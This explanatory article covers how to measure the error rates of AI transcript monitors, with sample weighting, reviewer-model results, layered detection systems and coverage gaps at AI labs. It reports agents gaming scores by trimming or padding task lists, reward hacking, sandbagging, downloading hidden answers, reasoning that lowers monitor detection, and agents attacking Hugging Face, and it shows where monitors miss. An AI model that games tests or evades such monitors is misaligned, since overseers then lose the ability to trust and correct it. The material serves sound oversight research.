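Reviewers usually read a much larger share of the flagged records than of the unflagged ones, so the raw counts from their sample are misleading. Suppose a screen flags 1,000 of a million transcripts. Reviewers read 200 of those and find 100 bad. They also read 3,000 of the other 999,000 and find one bad. Each flagged transcript in the sample represents 1,000/200 = 5 transcripts in the log, and each unflagged one represents 999,000/3,000 = 333.

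| | Raw count in the sample | Weighted to the whole log |
|---|---|---|
| Bad and flagged | 100 | 500 |
| Bad and not flagged | 1 | 333 |
| Share of bad transcripts caught | 99% | 60% |
| Share of ordinary transcripts flagged | 3.2% | 0.05% |

The raw counts make the screen look better at catching bad transcripts than it is, and much worse at avoiding false alarms. The weighted catch rate depends on a single missed transcript, so its 95% interval runs from 21% to 98%. The false-positive rate is much more certain because it is based on 100 false alarms.

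*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* uses weights of this kind. Its researchers aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They calculated that a usable estimate of the catch rate needs about 100 confirmed faults. With random sampling, that means reading about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten is faulty, or about a million if one in 10,000 is. Even with their more efficient design, they struggled to reach 100 confirmed faults.

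The mix of tasks in the test set may also differ from the mix in live use. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a rule that flags an agent when suspicion builds up over several steps. The rule added eight detections and one false alarm on one set of tasks, but two detections and five false alarms on another. An operator who had tested it only on the first set would have greatly overestimated its performance on the second.

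To correct for the mix, the operator measures the false-positive rate for each kind of task and averages the rates, weighted by each task's share of live runs. If a screen flags 1% of ordinary bug fixes and 30% of ordinary security tests, its false-positive rate is 15.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but about 1.6% on live runs that are 98% bug fixes and 2% security tests. Such differences do occur in practice. The benchmark scanners flagged almost all transcripts from CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, for access to hidden answers, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task.

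### Measured error rates of model-based reviewers

The benchmark study gives some of the most complete error rates for language models that review transcripts. People checked 742 transcripts, and these are the results after weighting:

| Fault | Transcripts checked | GPT-5.4: caught | GPT-5.4: false-positive rate | Claude Sonnet 4.6: caught | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
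| Agent could see the answer | 333 | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Answer easy to guess | 79 | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Broken tools | 167 | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

The catch rates are imprecise, with an interval of 42% to 100% for GPT-5.4 on broken tools. The people who checked the transcripts could also see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their grades. False-positive rates of 3% to 16% are far too high for screening a million live runs but acceptable for auditing a benchmark with a few hundred transcripts, where one confirmed fault may prompt a repair. For instance, the scanners flagged that agents could read the answers to some CORE-Bench tasks in the plotting code.

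Some false alarms came from missing background knowledge. CORE-Bench leaves software packages uninstalled because installing them is part of the task, but the scanners flagged this as a fault. Flagging every transcript that either model flagged caught 75% of the cases of visible answers but raised the false-positive rate to 20%. Requiring the two models to agree more closely lowered the false-positive rate to 4% but also reduced the share of cases caught to 39%.

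#### Cheating and honest failure

An ordinary failure can look like cheating. In Kezendirane's experiment, an agent had to match fictional orders with delivery records. It could see its score, the share of orders in its chosen list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. Honest mistakes could also raise the score above the agent's real progress. Kezendirane labelled each run by replaying its actions, so the labels did not depend on anyone's opinion of the transcript.

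In 60 runs, a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, made 14 attempts to cheat and had 35 honest failures. The monitors received each run's full log and a list of the changes each action made.

| Monitor | Attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt listing the two tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt defining cheating by its effect | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining cheating by its effect | 9 | 1 |
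| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Rewording the small monitor's prompt mostly traded misses for false alarms, while the more capable model gave a better combination of the two. The fixed rules did best, but they had an advantage because they use the same definitions of the two tricks as the labels. The samples are also small, so one false alarm in 35 honest failures is compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 15%.

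Kezendirane also tested a trick that no rule or prompt mentioned. The agent added extra orders to its list and completed them, which raised the share of completed orders even though the required work was unfinished. Gemini flagged none of five such runs and none of 25 new ones, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. The small monitor, given the full log, flagged all 25 of the new runs and none of 25 similar honest runs. But its explanations described actions that had not happened, so it may have been reacting to something other than the trick. When it also received the list of changes, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs.

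#### Newer models and larger datasets

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on agent transcripts that METR had collected and people had labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability). In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to do the task badly and then removed those instructions from its reasoning. At that false-positive rate, a million ordinary runs would produce 50,000 false alarms.

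Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are not suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. With a catch rate d and a false-positive rate f, the estimate is

share of bad runs = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

If the auditor flags 80% of bad runs (d), 5% of good runs (f) and 12.5% of all runs, about 10% of the runs are bad. This estimate is unreliable when misconduct is rare. If one run in 10,000 is bad, the auditor flags 5.0075% of runs, compared with 5% if none were bad, and an error of 0.01 percentage points in f would be larger than that difference.

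Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs, although Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked. In one case reported in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the model stopped refusing when the researchers removed the word "silently" from the material under review. If models refuse more often when a transcript describes an attack, leaving refusals out of the test makes the catch rate look too high. The operator can count each refusal as a miss, or send those transcripts to a person and count the extra work.

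A transcript may not contain the necessary evidence. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which one agent worked out the answer from the data it was given, while another downloaded the hidden answers. Both received full marks. The paper's program monitors the computer system on which the agent runs, so it records facts that transcripts omit, such as how the agent's files reached the scoring program. It was 96% accurate at distinguishing tasks that only allowed cheating from runs in which the agent cheated, compared with 36% for a detector that used only transcripts.

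An accuracy figure combines misses and false alarms. Zheng and colleagues had people judge 456 runs, 69% of which contained reward hacking. A screen that labeled runs as hacked or clean with 96% accuracy on that mix could have a false-positive rate anywhere from zero, if all its errors were misses, to 13%, if they were all false alarms.

#### Access to the agent's reasoning

A monitor can miss more violations when it sees more text. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review logs of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security test. The reviewer missed 19% of the logs containing a violation when it saw only the agent's actions, and 51% when it also saw the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of logs, so the precision of these figures is unknown.

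METR found a similar effect in a real incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it. Reasoning that justifies an action may make the monitor less likely to flag it. Exame mentions other research in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not, so an operator should test the monitor on the same logs with and without the reasoning.

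### What working systems report

Companies that run large screens tend to publish how many alerts they had, which is not a false-alarm rate. An alert count includes real problems and leaves out any the screen missed. It does give an upper limit on the number of false alarms.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitoring of tens of millions of internal coding runs had produced about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. It gave no false-alarm rate. If there were at least ten million runs and nearly all were ordinary, at most about 1 in 10,000 ordinary runs led to a moderate alert. That is low for a model-based monitor, but a monitor that missed nearly everything could produce the same numbers, and the count excludes less severe alerts. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently. This is a useful check, although people mostly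 report what is easy to notice.

The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is much higher for Codenotary, a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents. It says that its product checks more than three million interactions a day and that about 7% of them, or about 210,000, set off an alert, according to the trade site Techzine. Codenotary gives no false-alarm rate, and if few interactions are really bad, the rate could be anything up to about 7%. Techzine nevertheless calls all 210,000 "potentially unsafe or non-compliant". The alerts range from exposed passwords to excessive token use. Reading a day's alerts at one minute each would take about 440 people a full working day.

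Google DeepMind used a prototype to review about a million coding-agent tasks after they had finished. According to Diario TI, the company says that most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or from agents trying too hard, not from hostile intent. This doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because a flag can be correct even when the agent meant no harm, such as when it misunderstands a task and deletes the wrong files.

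#### Layered systems

Google's cloud division sells a system that resembles the screens described here. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Fast statistical and machine-learning detectors pick out unusual sessions.
2. A further analysis examines those sessions, decides whether they are a threat and explains why.
3. The last layer looks at individual tool calls and their parameters.

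*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system in which the first layer covers all traffic and a language model does the closer reading. The system was in private preview in September 2026, and Google publishes no error rate in its overview.

Layers save money, but later layers can't catch what the first one misses. If the first layer passes on 80% of bad sessions and 1% of ordinary ones, and the model then flags 90% of the bad sessions and 2% of the ordinary ones it receives, the whole system catches 72% of bad sessions and flags 0.02% of ordinary ones. The 2% has to be measured on sessions the first layer selected, because these are harder to judge than average. Pogorelec gives the example of a user who asks to see an inventory 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly, which is unusual but breaks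 no rule, and a model that rarely flags ordinary sessions might well flag this one.

Google also plans to let customers write their own detectors and check them on past traffic. If that traffic is unlabeled, the check gives only an alert count. A customer can estimate what share of alerts are false by reading the flagged sessions, but needs planted anomalies or a sample of unflagged sessions to find anomalies the detector missed.

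The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses language models to look for cheating in its own tests of AI agents. CAISI also contributed to a paper with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators on how to prepare logs, design a scanner and validate it in repeated rounds. CAISI's post *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes that paper but gives no error rate for CAISI's own scanners.

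#### Coverage and delay

Even an accurate screen misses problems in logs that never reach it. DeepMind proposes measuring coverage, response time and the ability to detect problems. If bad runs are as likely as others to reach the screen, the share of bad runs caught is the coverage multiplied by the catch rate. With 90% coverage and a 90% catch rate, the screen catches 81% of bad runs.

Operators can easily overestimate a screen's coverage. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later. In the summer of 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research examined the system from inside the company. They found that about 10% of the traffic it should have covered between May and July might have gone unreviewed, according to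 Diario TI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this. An operator can look for such gaps by having a test agent misbehave in its normal working environment, so that the record must pass through every step between the agent and the reviewer. Planting a transcript directly in the screen's input would skip the earlier steps and miss any gaps there.

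Anthropic reviews some of its internal traffic by randomly sampling 0.2% of it, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic, according to Diario TI. If there are 100 bad runs, a sample at that rate has about an 18% chance of including at least one, and it takes about 1,500 bad runs to raise that chance to 95%. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic also get through only about 30 summaries a week.

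After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring system, which it described in October 2026. The system combines detectors that read a model's internal activations, a language model that reads the transcript, and an agent that investigates suspicious cases. For sensitive work, it also checks network logs. According to OpenAI, a replay of the attack showed that the new monitors would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay shows that the system can catch an attack its designers already knew about, but it is little evidence that the system would catch a different one. Outside the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, alerts reach the responsible staff only during working hours, and they are switched off for internal traffic from the coding agent Codex. Diario TI lists false alarms among the limits on these alerts.
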